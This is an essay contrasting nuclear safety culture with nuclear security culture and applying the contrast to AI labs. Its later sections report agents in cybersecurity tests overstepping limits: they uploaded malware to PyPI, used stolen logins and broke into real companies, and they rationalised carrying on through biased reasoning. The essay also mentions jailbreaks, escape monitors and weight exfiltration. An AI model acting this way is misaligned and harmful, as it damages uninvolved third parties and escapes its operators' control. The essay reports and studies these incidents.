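# Nuclear safety culture and nuclear security culture, and what AI labs can learn from the difference

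## How the nuclear industry defined safety culture and then security culture

Nuclear safety culture and nuclear security culture are the attitudes, habits and working arrangements by which people at nuclear sites keep radioactive material from doing harm. In the nuclear industry, safety means preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, whether the cause is nature, equipment or human error, such as an operator misreading a gauge. Security means preventing, detecting and responding to deliberate acts such as theft, sabotage and unauthorised access. These acts can involve insiders, such as an operator who sells a door code.

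The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set out the concept of safety culture after the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and published its guide to security culture in 2008. The distinction also matters to AI labs, because they have to prevent accidents with their systems and keep intruders out of them.

### Safety culture after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 the operators of Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a turbine spinning down could briefly power the plant's own pumps. The reactor's power surged out of control and explosions destroyed it. Thirty-one plant and emergency workers died, and the authorities evacuated 135,000 people. Four months later Soviet scientists described the accident at a meeting in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the IAEA's director general, summarised their account in the IAEA's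 *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1.

The phrase "nuclear safety culture" appears there almost in passing, without a definition. INSAG had concluded that the accident came from "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", which features of the reactor then amplified. It recommended that plants put one senior member of the operations staff in full charge of safety, review their procedures properly, and supplement the procedures with a safety culture. It wanted plants to use this "reinforcement process" together with "the necessary disciplinary measures". In this first form, the idea was close to obedience, since a better culture was meant to help people follow the rules that the operators had broken.

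INSAG then made safety culture a fundamental principle of management in the IAEA's *Basic safety principles for nuclear power plants* (1988), or INSAG-3. Readers asked what the term meant and how to check whether a plant had it. INSAG answered in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4, which defined safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", a nuclear plant's safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

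INSAG's definition names organisations as well as individuals because safety requires both management that funds training adequately and staff who think about the procedures they follow, and neither can make up for the lack of the other. "Characteristics" covers structures such as reporting lines and budgets, and "attitudes" covers habits of thought. "Overriding priority" means that safety comes first when it conflicts with output. INSAG wanted each operating company to declare in writing that it would put safety before production targets and project schedules if necessary. The last phrase of the definition makes attention proportionate, since some issues warrant much more of it than others.

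The group then described each level's part in safety culture, starting with governments, which pass the laws and give the regulator money and independence. Company boards publish a safety policy, hire enough experienced staff so that people don't have to rush, and set up an internal safety unit that reports to senior management. Managers below them define who is responsible for what, train staff to understand the consequences of mistakes, and avoid tying bonuses to output alone.

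INSAG asked individuals for a questioning attitude, "a rigorous and prudent approach", and communication. The questioning attitude is a list of questions that a worker runs through before a task, including "Do I understand the task?", "What can go wrong?" and "What do I do if a fault occurs?" Rigour and prudence mean following the procedure, avoiding shortcuts, and stopping to think when something unexpected happens. Communication means getting useful information from others, passing it on, and documenting both routine and unusual results.

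It discussed mistakes in a much less disciplinary tone than that of 1986. INSAG wanted managers to see an error "less as a matter of concern than as a source of experience", and to encourage staff to find, report and correct flaws in their own work so that others could avoid them. Managers would still discipline gross negligence and repeated failings, but INSAG called this "a delicate balance" and said they must not punish people in a way that leads them to hide their errors.

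INSAG expected every organisation to respond to all this with "But this is what we do already", so it looked for evidence. It reasoned that nobody can inspect an attitude directly, but that attitudes have visible effects. An assessor can ask whether staff follow a procedure when a quicker way is available, whether they report errors that had no apparent consequences, how many work orders are pending, and how long safety systems stay out of service. INSAG offered its longer list of questions as an aid to self-examination and warned against using it as a yes-or-no checklist.

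### What the Chernobyl operators had not been told

By then, the account of Chernobyl that had given rise to the term was in doubt. Two Soviet expert groups had re-examined the accident, and INSAG revised its account in INSAG-7, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The new version centers on the reactor's control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the chain reaction. Each rod had a section of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with water beneath it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction there briefly sped up. An emergency shutdown with nearly all the rods withdrawn could therefore raise the power before lowering it.

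Another flaw in the reactor made any such rise in power dangerous. Under the test conditions, a rise in power produced more steam in the core, which increased the power further. INSAG was not certain what started the surge, but it judged that inserting the rods was probably decisive.

Specialists had known about the rods for more than two years. They saw the effect in late 1983 during the start-up of the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and, according to a Soviet state commission whose report INSAG annexed to its own, during the start-up of Chernobyl Unit 4. In 1984 the chief design organisation told all plants with this type of reactor that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. It never imposed the limit, and INSAG wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten". The commission found that nobody changed the operating procedures to reflect the danger or explained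 it to staff. Operators had a rule about keeping a minimum reserve of rods in the core, but they thought its purpose was to keep the power evenly spread and did not know that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

A 1975 accident in a reactor of the same type at Leningrad had also been a warning, but officials blamed it on a manufacturing defect. The IAEA advisers concluded that the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had happened at Leningrad or why, because the organisations running the plants did not exchange such information. The Soviet commission said the designers had kept silent about the reactor's hazards because they failed to grasp how serious the consequences of an operator's mistake could be.

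INSAG also withdrew some of its criticisms of the operators. In 1986 it had reported that safety procedures forbade running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of thermal power, but no such rule existed. It still faulted the operators for letting the reserve of control rods fall below the minimum and for changing the test on the spot when the reactor would not reach the planned power. It now found that safety culture had been deficient throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organisations as well as at the plant. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's former deputy chief engineer, thought parts of this revised account were wrong too. In the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* (NEI), he rejected the view that a high flow of coolant had made boiling begin at the bottom of the core. He had his own conduct to defend, and his objection does not change the history of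 the control rods. The problem with the rods was known, and a letter about it had been sent, but the people at the controls still did not know. That history is a strong argument for open reporting, the practice of reporting errors and near misses without fear and sharing the lessons widely.

### Security culture and the credible threat

Security culture grew out of the work of guarding nuclear material. In June 2000, experts discussing whether to revise the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material endorsed a list of basic principles. One was that every organisation involved in physical protection should give "due priority" to security culture. The IAEA's Board of Governors endorsed the list in September 2001, and the parties to the convention wrote it into an amendment in July 2005. According to a later IAEA handbook, the amendment took effect in 2016 and made the principles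 binding on the parties.

The amendment did not specify what a security culture consists of. The IAEA did so in a 2008 guide, *Nuclear Security Culture*, number 7 in its Nuclear Security Series. The guide defines it as "the assembly of characteristics, attitudes and behaviour of individuals, organizations and institutions" that supports and enhances nuclear security. This definition closely follows the one for safety culture but omits the words "overriding priority". The IAEA still wanted security to override operational demands where necessary, but it left senior managers to resolve conflicts between security and safety by weighing the overall risk.

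The IAEA built its model of security culture on the belief that a credible threat exists, from insiders as well as outsiders, and that nuclear security is important. It wrote that an effective security culture will not exist without this belief. The model starts there because most people at a nuclear plant will never meet a saboteur, whereas anyone who works with pumps knows that pumps fail. The outsiders the IAEA had in mind were criminals and terrorists who might steal material for a bomb, or sabotage a site or a shipment. Insiders are people with authorised access, who might misuse it or help an outsider.

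This belief shapes how a plant treats its own people. The guide calls for staff screening that matches the risks of each job, is repeated where appropriate, and covers every level of the organisation, including contractors, temporary staff and visitors. Screeners look for risk factors such as drug and alcohol abuse, and managers learn to spot behaviour that may signal trouble. Under the guide, staff are also expected to deal with each other in "openness and trust", while the programme against insiders requires them to watch for unusual occurrences involving those same colleagues and report them.

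It also shapes how staff handle information. They classify sensitive documents, store them separately, and share them on a need-to-know basis, only with authorised people whose work requires them. According to the IAEA, safety culture calls for everyone to share information openly, while security culture requires people to respond immediately to threats and incidents and to restrict what they say about them.

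The same caution extends to checking whether security culture works. The IAEA's 2017 handbook *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* describes how a team of a plant's own staff can do this using surveys, interviews, documents and observation. The agency expected most organisations to prefer self-assessment to outside review because of confidentiality, but warned that insiders bring biases and may need external help. It also noted that most nuclear workers now accept safety as their own responsibility, while some regard security as somebody else's job and a few consider it unnecessary or even harmful. This is a serious weakness because security culture depends on a shared belief in the threat.

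### Where the two cultures differ and what they share

| | Safety culture | Security culture |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Equipment failure, natural events, honest mistakes | An adversary: someone who intends harm and adapts to the defences |
| View of colleagues | Fallible, and well placed to notice problems | Trusted after vetting, though any of them could be an insider threat |
| Default rule for information | Share it, including with other plants | Restrict it to authorised people with a need to know |
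| What staff report, and to whom | Errors, near misses and faults, to managers, who pass the lessons to the regulator, designers and other operators | Suspicious events, breaches and weaknesses, to supervisors and security staff through set channels |
| Who is involved | Operators, designers, suppliers, researchers, safety regulators | Plant staff and regulators, with guards, police, intelligence services, the military and border officials |

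The columns describe defaults, and people on both sides depart from them. Many employees belong to both cultures at once, and the industry still argues over whether to merge the two. The IAEA listed a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and open two-way communication as principles of both. Its security guide also has a rule on mistakes much like INSAG's: after an error, people should ask "What went wrong?" and not "Who was wrong?", and managers should punish a violation more lightly if the person who committed it reported it. Both cultures treat staying silent about a problem as a failure, but they differ on how widely the report should be shared.

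Suppose an engineer is checking wiring diagrams at a power plant. She finds that its two backup cooling pumps, which the designers meant to be independent, both get their starting signal from the same relay. If that relay fails, neither pump starts.

Under safety culture, she writes the finding down and tells her shift supervisor and the plant's safety unit. Management informs the regulator and the designer, and the warning goes on to every plant that may have the same wiring. Telling more people is reasonable because it does not make an accidental failure more likely, and it shortens the time that other reactors run with the fault. The history of the control rods shows what can happen when such a warning does not reach everyone who needs it.

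Under security culture, the same finding could also help a saboteur, because an attacker who knows about it needs to reach only one relay instead of disabling two pumps. She reports it just as promptly to her supervisor and the security staff, who tell the people who will repair and guard the relay and the authority that oversees the plant's security. She does not mention it in the canteen, and nobody puts it in a general bulletin. This is reasonable too, because the chance of sabotage does depend on who knows. If one vetted employee in 10,000 is disloyal, a message to 20 people has about a 0.2 per cent chance of reaching such a person, and a bulletin to 5,000 people has about a 39 per cent chance.

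For the first hour, safety culture and security culture lead to nearly the same response to a faulty relay. The person who finds the fault reports it, and the plant starts on a repair. An engineer at another plant with the same relay would routinely hear about the fault under safety culture, but under security culture he would hear only if someone decided he needed to know.

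## Should nuclear plants have one culture or two?

Safety culture and security culture developed separately, partly because safety specialists wanted to keep them apart. The National Academy of Sciences' *Brazil-U.S. Workshop on Strengthening the Culture of Nuclear Safety and Security* (2015) records an account by Claudio Almeida of Brazil's nuclear regulator, who had spent 14 years at the IAEA. In 2002, he said, soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety met to review their progress. They agreed that terrorism against nuclear plants was a serious concern, but left it out of their group sessions because it was outside the convention's scope and too sensitive to discuss there. Almeida said that safety professionals saw the overlap between the two fields but for a long time refused to combine them.

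Few people in the industry now defend that degree of separation. The argument is over whether managers should coordinate two cultures or build a single one.

### Two cultures under one management

In *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-24, 2010), the IAEA's safety advisory group, INSAG, argued for coordinating the two fields. It first pointed out that both try to prevent a large release of radioactive material, and that the same equipment often serves both. A thick containment building holds radioactivity in during an accident and keeps attackers out. Engineers install backup systems in case one set fails, and these also force a saboteur to disable several targets.

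A barrier that slows attackers can also slow firefighters or block an escape route. Guards may take up positions from which their own fire could hit important safety equipment. Heavy bunkering makes routine inspection harder, and an electrician who cuts power to an area for maintenance may also switch off its surveillance system. INSAG therefore wanted each site to have a single management structure with ultimate responsibility for both safety and security. Specialists in each would look for a solution together and, if they could not meet both needs, choose the option that minimised overall risk to the public.

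That rule suits doors and fences, because both specialists can see them. It is harder to apply to information, where INSAG kept each culture's own rule on sharing, with exceptions in both directions. The public may need some general facts about security, and some safety work needs protection. For example, engineers use a probabilistic safety analysis to work out which combinations of failures would damage a reactor and how likely each one is, and an attacker could use it to choose targets. INSAG left these exceptions to management and did not explain how a safety engineer could challenge a refusal to share information.

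### The case for a single culture

Thirteen years later, INSAG returned to the subject with its security counterpart, the Advisory Group on Nuclear Security (AdSec), in the IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023). The two groups wrote that separate cultures had been "necessary and useful" when strengthening security first became a priority, but that they now wanted the two closer together. Their wording varies on how close. In the discussion, they propose "enhanced coordination" between the cultures, with a joint culture as a possible long-term goal. In the concluding comments, they call for "a strongly coordinated culture", and in the formal recommendations, they call for one integrated culture "rather than two separate cultures".

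A plant manager could improve coordination between safety and security with regular meetings, but would have to rethink training, reporting and promotion to build a single culture. Most of the groups' reasoning supports the more modest goal of better coordination. The groups wrote in their own name, and their recommendations do not necessarily represent the IAEA's view.

The groups' best argument is that security staff cannot do their job without safety staff. A plant has to decide which equipment to guard most heavily, which means knowing what a saboteur would have to break to release radioactivity. In a complex plant, only safety experts can work that out. The groups also thought that secrecy was hurting security, because people share too little information to understand the threats they face. They wanted professionals to judge how confidential each kind of information is, rather than follow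 a single rule, and to make sure it reaches the people who need it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had already chosen to use one term, "safety culture", for both safety and security. Its 2011 policy statement on safety culture covers security too, and the NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Security* explains why. After September 2001, the NRC ordered plants to tighten security, and in the following years it found several violations that it traced to poor safety culture. In the most visible case, security officers were sleeping in a "ready room" during their shift. Elsewhere the NRC found weak supervision, complacency, poor training and barriers to raising concerns.

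INSAG had warned safety staff about much the same failings in 1991, so the NRC had good reason to ask guards and reactor operators to share a set of working habits. The NRC's examples are less relevant to information, because nobody needed access to a secret to see that a guard was asleep.

A single culture also carries a risk for security, which is the newer and weaker of the two. A plant that merges them may end up with its old safety culture and a few added security rules, such as rules about badges. Glesner (2020) pointed out that the concept of security culture came mostly from work on safety culture. At the 2015 workshop, William Tobey of Harvard University said that one mark of a good security culture is that security gets the same priority as safety.

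### What researchers found in daily work

Ylönen and Björkman (2023), in *Integrated management of safety and security (IMSS) in the nuclear industry*, found signs of this imbalance in Finland. They analysed documents from the IAEA and the World Institute for Nuclear Security, an organisation that promotes good security practice, and interviewed safety and security experts at two power companies and the national regulator. Security ranked below safety. People assumed their organisation's culture would integrate the two automatically, and did not identify or assess safety and security risks together. This separation is becoming more dangerous as plants go digital, because an intruder in a control system can cause an accident. Ylönen and Björkman saw the gap between the two fields as a reason for more integration.

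Glesner, Geysmans and Turcanu were more doubtful about integration in *Two sides of the same coin?* (2022). They studied one nuclear research centre in Belgium, where Glesner did fieldwork from October 2018 to June 2019 for his doctoral thesis, *Safety and security in and through practice* (2022). He interviewed about 20 people, most from the centre's safety and security units and three from the national regulator. He also sat in on meetings and security training courses, and ran a workshop in which eight employees played safety or security managers.

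Managers told him that safety and security shared a goal and supported each other, but the people doing the work described more friction. Members of the nuclear safety unit complained that security staff had changed an X-ray machine without the approval that any radiation source needs. They also complained that the security unit would not admit an unvetted specialist for an urgent repair, even with five guards around him. An employee on a training course was not allowed to send colleagues instructions for handling certain hazardous materials, though the instructions would have helped them.

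Glesner and colleagues traced many of these conflicts to three contradictions. Safety calls for trusting people, sharing information and keeping movement free, while security calls for distrusting those same people and restricting information and movement. They argued that closer integration cannot remove these contradictions, and proposed "tension venues", which are meetings or other settings where staff discuss the conflicts openly and work through them. One interviewee had heard of two inspectors who resolved such a conflict on the spot at a hospital. The safety inspector wanted a sign warning of radioactive material, but the security inspector feared it would help a thief find the material. They agreed to put the sign somewhere less visible to the public.

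This evidence comes from a single site, and the researchers did not test their proposed venues. Some of the friction also had ordinary causes. The safety and security units rarely met, their staff came from different professions, and the security unit was much less established. Better management could have prevented the dispute over the X-ray machine, but somebody would still have had to choose between keeping the handling instructions secret and making them available.

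### Who decides when safety staff may see a secret?

People who want two coordinated cultures and people who want one both accept shared working habits, joint management, and the need to keep some information restricted. The hard question for either arrangement is who decides when safety staff may have information that others hold for security reasons. Under the need-to-know rule, the holder of the information usually decides, and may not know what else it could be used for. An engineer who could use it cannot ask for it, because she does not know it exists.

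Five months after the attacks of September 2001, and nine years before the accident at Fukushima, the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for terrorists crashing an aircraft into a reactor. It did not publish the part of the order known as B.5.b, which dealt with keeping a damaged plant under control. *NISA kept U.S. plans for nuke plant failure to itself* (Asahi Shimbun, 2012) gives the details. Guidance written in 2006 required every US plant to be ready for a total loss of power, with portable batteries, containers of compressed air, procedures for working the vent valves and core-cooling systems by hand, and operators trained to carry them out.

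The NRC briefed Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), on these measures in 2006 and 2008. NISA did not tell the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima No. 1 plant, about them. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off all power there. Three reactors melted down, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings.

Japanese newspapers reported two different explanations of why NISA kept quiet. Tatsuya Taguchi, a NISA official, told The Japan Times that the Americans had allowed no notes, handed over no documents, and forbidden NISA to discuss the briefings with outsiders, including the power companies. Former NISA officials told the Asahi Shimbun that the agency had looked at ways of using the measures in Japan but told nobody, because it did not see a total power failure as an imminent threat.

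Both accounts may be true. Taguchi's account shifts the blame to Washington, which is a reason for some caution. But even if NISA was complacent, the secrecy mattered, because no engineer at TEPCO could tell the agency that it was wrong, so NISA's judgement was the only one that counted.

TEPCO later concluded that it could have found out about B.5.b anyway. Its paper *How Did We Come to Know about B.5.b?* (2012), subtitled "It Passed by Our Unobservant Eyes Many Times", lists the public traces the company had missed. The US government's official gazette had published a rule in April 2008 about the loss of large areas of a plant. The US National Research Council had publicly recommended emergency water sprays for spent fuel pools. European power companies had considered portable equipment for severe accidents in requirements they revised in April 2001, five months before the attacks that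 led to B.5.b.

The European example shows that the basic idea was neither secret nor specific to terrorism. Still, these clues are much easier to recognise in hindsight. A company that was not looking for them would have had to connect a fuel-pool study with an American legal notice, then guess the instructions that NISA had already heard in full.

The instructions would have helped most clearly with venting reactor 1, which means releasing steam from the containment vessel before the pressure gets too high. According to The Japan Times, the plant's director ordered his staff to prepare for this at 12:06 a.m. on 12 March, and they opened the valves at 2:30 p.m., more than 14 hours later and about an hour before the building exploded. A TEPCO official told the Asahi Shimbun that a fully prepared crew would not have had to begin by discussing how to open the valves. The NRC's executive director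 for operations said that B.5.b could have been applied at Fukushima.

It is harder to say whether the measures would have prevented the meltdowns. The batteries and compressed air would have had to survive the tsunami, and the crews would have had to use them on several reactors at once. Venting relieves pressure but doesn't cool the fuel, so the outcome would have depended largely on how long staff could run the cooling systems by hand. TEPCO might also have been slow to buy the equipment, since the same official admitted that the company had not treated planning for severe accidents as urgent. B.5.b would probably have saved hours at reactor 1, and possibly more.

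Supporters of a single culture can argue that the NRC treated B.5.b as a counterterrorism measure when it was a plan for losing all power, whatever the cause, and that someone responsible for both fields would have been more likely to think of earthquakes and floods. But putting both jobs in one organisation did not get the warning to the people who needed it. The United States already had one regulator for safety and security, and that regulator imposed the secrecy. NISA did not act on what it heard, even though it was a nuclear safety agency.

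Supporters of two cultures can answer that the need-to-know rule was sound and the NRC applied it badly. The NRC could have kept the attack scenarios secret and still told every operator to make sure it could open its vents without power. That advice would have helped a terrorist very little. Taguchi said the NRC made part of the guideline public in August 2011 because the accident had shown that people needed it. But nobody separated the useful advice from the secret material until after the disaster, and two cultures can work only if someone has the job of doing this in advance.

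### Secrets during an emergency

Responders have even less time once an attack has begun. Glesner also studied emergency response in Belgium, where firefighters, medics, police and other services normally share information through a common log. In 2016 and 2020 the government issued special decrees on terrorist attacks. The 2020 decree gave prosecutors a leading role and cut the number of people on each committee to limit who saw sensitive information. The judicial committees now keep a separate, confidential log.

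Prosecutors have good reasons for this, since they need to preserve evidence and the attackers may still be at large. Rescuers worry about information they will not receive. After a 2017 airport exercise, a provincial crisis manager learned that the police had also intervened somewhere else without informing the other services. A fire commander told the inquiry into the 2016 attacks that his crew saw smoke and did not imagine a bomb. He said they would have had a completely different picture of the operation if anyone had told them. The 2020 decree came later, so it did not cause that failure, but it could make similar ones more likely.

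None of this took place at a nuclear plant, but saboteurs at a reactor would create the same problem, with the added danger of radiation. INSAG offered a partial answer in the IAEA's 2010 report. It wanted operators to direct the response to both accidents and attacks from one command centre, and outside forces to consult the operator about safety risks before acting on the site. It also wanted the two sides to agree in advance on procedures for when there is no time to consult. That would settle, before any attack, at least some questions about who needs to know what.

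### What would settle the argument

Researchers can't compare plants by counting major accidents or successful attacks, because both are too rare. They could compare countries instead. According to the IAEA's 2023 report, Canada, Sweden, Britain and the United States have a single regulator for safety and security, while Australia and France have two. However, these countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison would prove little unless researchers also measured how information moves inside each system.

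Exercises would be a better test. The organisers could tell the security team something the safety team needs to know, such as that a stairwell is blocked or a pump is disabled, and time how long the information takes to reach the safety team. They could repeat the exercise at plants with joint teams and at plants with separate ones, and record how much unnecessary detail staff pass on with it.

Regulators could also audit documents they restricted in the past. Safety engineers with security clearance, from outside the office that restricted the documents, would read a sample and count how many contained a lesson other plants should have received. If they found almost none, two cultures with separate information rules would look safe enough. If they found many more cases like B.5.b, regulators would have to let someone other than the people who hold the secrets decide what to release, or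 at least give a safety engineer the right to see the secrets and argue for their release.

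## What "safety" and "security" mean at AI labs

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, use the words "safety" and "security" much more loosely than the nuclear industry does. "AI safety" can mean preventing accidents, such as a chatbot telling a patient to take the wrong dose of a medicine. It can also mean stopping people from misusing a model, or preventing misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. "AI security" can mean protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Others use the term to mean making a model resist attacks such as "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get around its restrictions), or to mean national security.

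*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces the broad meaning of "safety" to the mid-2000s, when researchers used the word for the problem of keeping a future superhuman AI beneficial and under control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) focused on accidents, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also included malicious use.

This looseness causes practical problems. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a US government research programme on safe learning systems excluded work on defending those systems against adversaries. It also describes how researchers could ask for "AI safety" rules, assuming that these include security, while policymakers who are used to separating the two write rules that leave security out.

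### How governments use the words

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, changed the name of the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to the AI Security Institute. His department said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but the department announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

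Ten days later the government told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary business. "Security" in the institute's British name therefore covers misalignment too. It refers to protecting the country and its citizens, whether or not the danger starts with an attacker.

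The United States also dropped the word "safety". On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden malicious behaviour in AI systems from rival countries and oppose foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He didn't mention accidents or misalignment when he listed the centre's tasks.

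The European Union kept both words. In July 2025 it published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One of its chapters is called "Safety and Security", and the European Commission notes that it concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, puts the two kinds of measure in separate commitments:

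- Safety measures deal with what a model does and who may use it. Developers can filter its training data, train it to refuse certain requests, monitor its inputs and outputs, or give access to vetted users first. These measures have to withstand jailbreaks.
- Security measures protect the model and the buildings and computers that hold it from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. A developer does not need them for a model that is less capable than one that anybody can already download.

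This division differs from the nuclear one because a safety measure under the code may have to deal with a determined attacker. The code also brings safety and security back together, since each company writes one framework for both and makes one decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable.

It also asks for a single "healthy risk culture". Signs of one include leaders who explain the framework to staff, employees who can challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and reporting channels that people use. The company also does not retaliate against staff who report serious risks to the authorities. Almost all of this could have come from INSAG's 1991 guide to safety culture. The examples do not include a shared belief that a credible threat exists, which is where the IAEA's model of security culture starts. A lab could therefore score well on them even if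 its staff thought preventing theft of the weights was someone else's job.

### Divide the two, combine them, or resist the merger

Lin and colleagues want AI researchers to divide the field by intent, as the nuclear industry does. They illustrate why with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from it. Bob repeats the calculation and compares the results. This catches random errors, but an attacker who alters the message can calculate a new checksum to match. To prevent this, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares only with Bob. The altered message may look the same in both cases, but a defence that works against random errors can fail against someone who knows how it works.

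Qi and colleagues write that a fault occurring by accident once in a million uses may occur every time for an attacker who knows how to trigger it. Engineers can often estimate the rate of accidents from past data, while security specialists have to plan for the worst case.

Qi and colleagues, however, define safety as preventing harm that a system does to the world around it, and security as protecting the system itself from outsiders. When somebody jailbreaks a chatbot, the broken restriction is a security failure and any harm that follows is a safety matter. They care less about the labels than about ensuring that risk managers cover both. Safety training, for example, reduces accidental harm quite well but often fails against jailbreaks, so anyone who tested it for only one of these would misjudge it.

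Distinguishing safety from security does not require separate departments. Lin and colleagues themselves recommend mixed teams and tests for both kinds of failure. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes "distinct yet parallel structures" that work together where their subjects overlap, which is close to what INSAG recommended for nuclear plants in 2010.

Others distrust the merger because they expect security to displace other aims. In response to the British renaming, AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, cited the British institute's new partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of AI. Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion piece that the American renaming marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness.

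These are quick reactions to announcements, and the British institute's later work only partly supports them. The government did exclude bias from the institute's focus. But the institute still investigates misalignment, and in August 2026 it reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. The critics have a stronger case against the American list of tasks, because a centre that looks only for "demonstrable" risks may be late to start work on risks that nobody has yet demonstrated.

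### Four cases

The nuclear line is easy to apply to some AI problems. The table also shows which measures the EU code offers for each.

| Case | Did a person intend harm? | Nuclear term | Measures in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose | No | Safety | Probably none, because the code covers only large-scale risks |
| A user asks for instructions for a weapon | Probably | Security | Safety measures, such as training the model to refuse |
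| A thief copies a model's weights | Yes | Security | Security measures |
| An AI agent breaks into outside computers | No | Neither fits | Mainly safety measures, such as monitoring |

Qi and colleagues note that some people try to provoke a model out of curiosity or for fun. The model usually cannot distinguish them from people who intend harm, and a refusal works the same way for everyone.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser, are harder to classify as a safety or security problem. A saboteur intends harm and adapts to the defences, while a failing pump does neither. An agent can adapt by trying another route whenever something blocks it, even though neither its developer nor its user wanted it to break in.

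### Anthropic's break-ins

This happened several times in 2026 to Anthropic, the lab that develops the Claude models. In July, after its competitor OpenAI disclosed that some of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and entered another company's systems, Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 of its test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the three incidents it found. Anthropic later discovered a fourth, from January.

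The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, and did not tell them which systems were off limits. But the internet connection was open, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that had built the tests.

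Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for the fictional company's employees to install software that did not exist. It then tried to publish malicious software under that name on PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get their software. It needed an email address to open an account, so it looked for a phone number to get one, and then for money to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen real systems installed the software within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details it obtained there to enter the company's database.

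Two other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognised the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An experimental model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised the company was not part of the test.

This was an accident on the part of Anthropic and Irregular. Both had overlooked an open connection, and nobody at either firm meant to attack a real company. But the security company still had a break-in to deal with. An intruder had stolen and used its login details, so it had to find out what the intruder had reached and close the way in, as it would after any other break-in. By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed anything.

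Anthropic's classification of the incidents changed as it investigated. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to both. In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which called the models' behaviour misaligned and identified two faults, recklessness and "biased reasoning", which meant reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on.

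The evidence for this came largely from experiments on Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of a real system in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

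The researchers also reran Mythos 5 from just before it settled on its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of runs, up from 11 per cent, but still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the software. Its mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains only part of what it did. However, Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide its actions.

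The remedies came from both safety and security. Anthropic strengthened the isolation of its riskiest tests and added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape. It asked its partners to check that each exercise has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it. It also asked them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". Anthropic concluded that it should have included in Mythos 5's training some exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task. Proper isolation would have prevented these break-ins, but training determines what a model does when isolation fails.

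### Treating a model as an insider

A lab could also borrow the nuclear idea of the insider threat. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wanted companies to treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. The EU code's definition of insider threats already includes "hostile operations" by AI models, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company.

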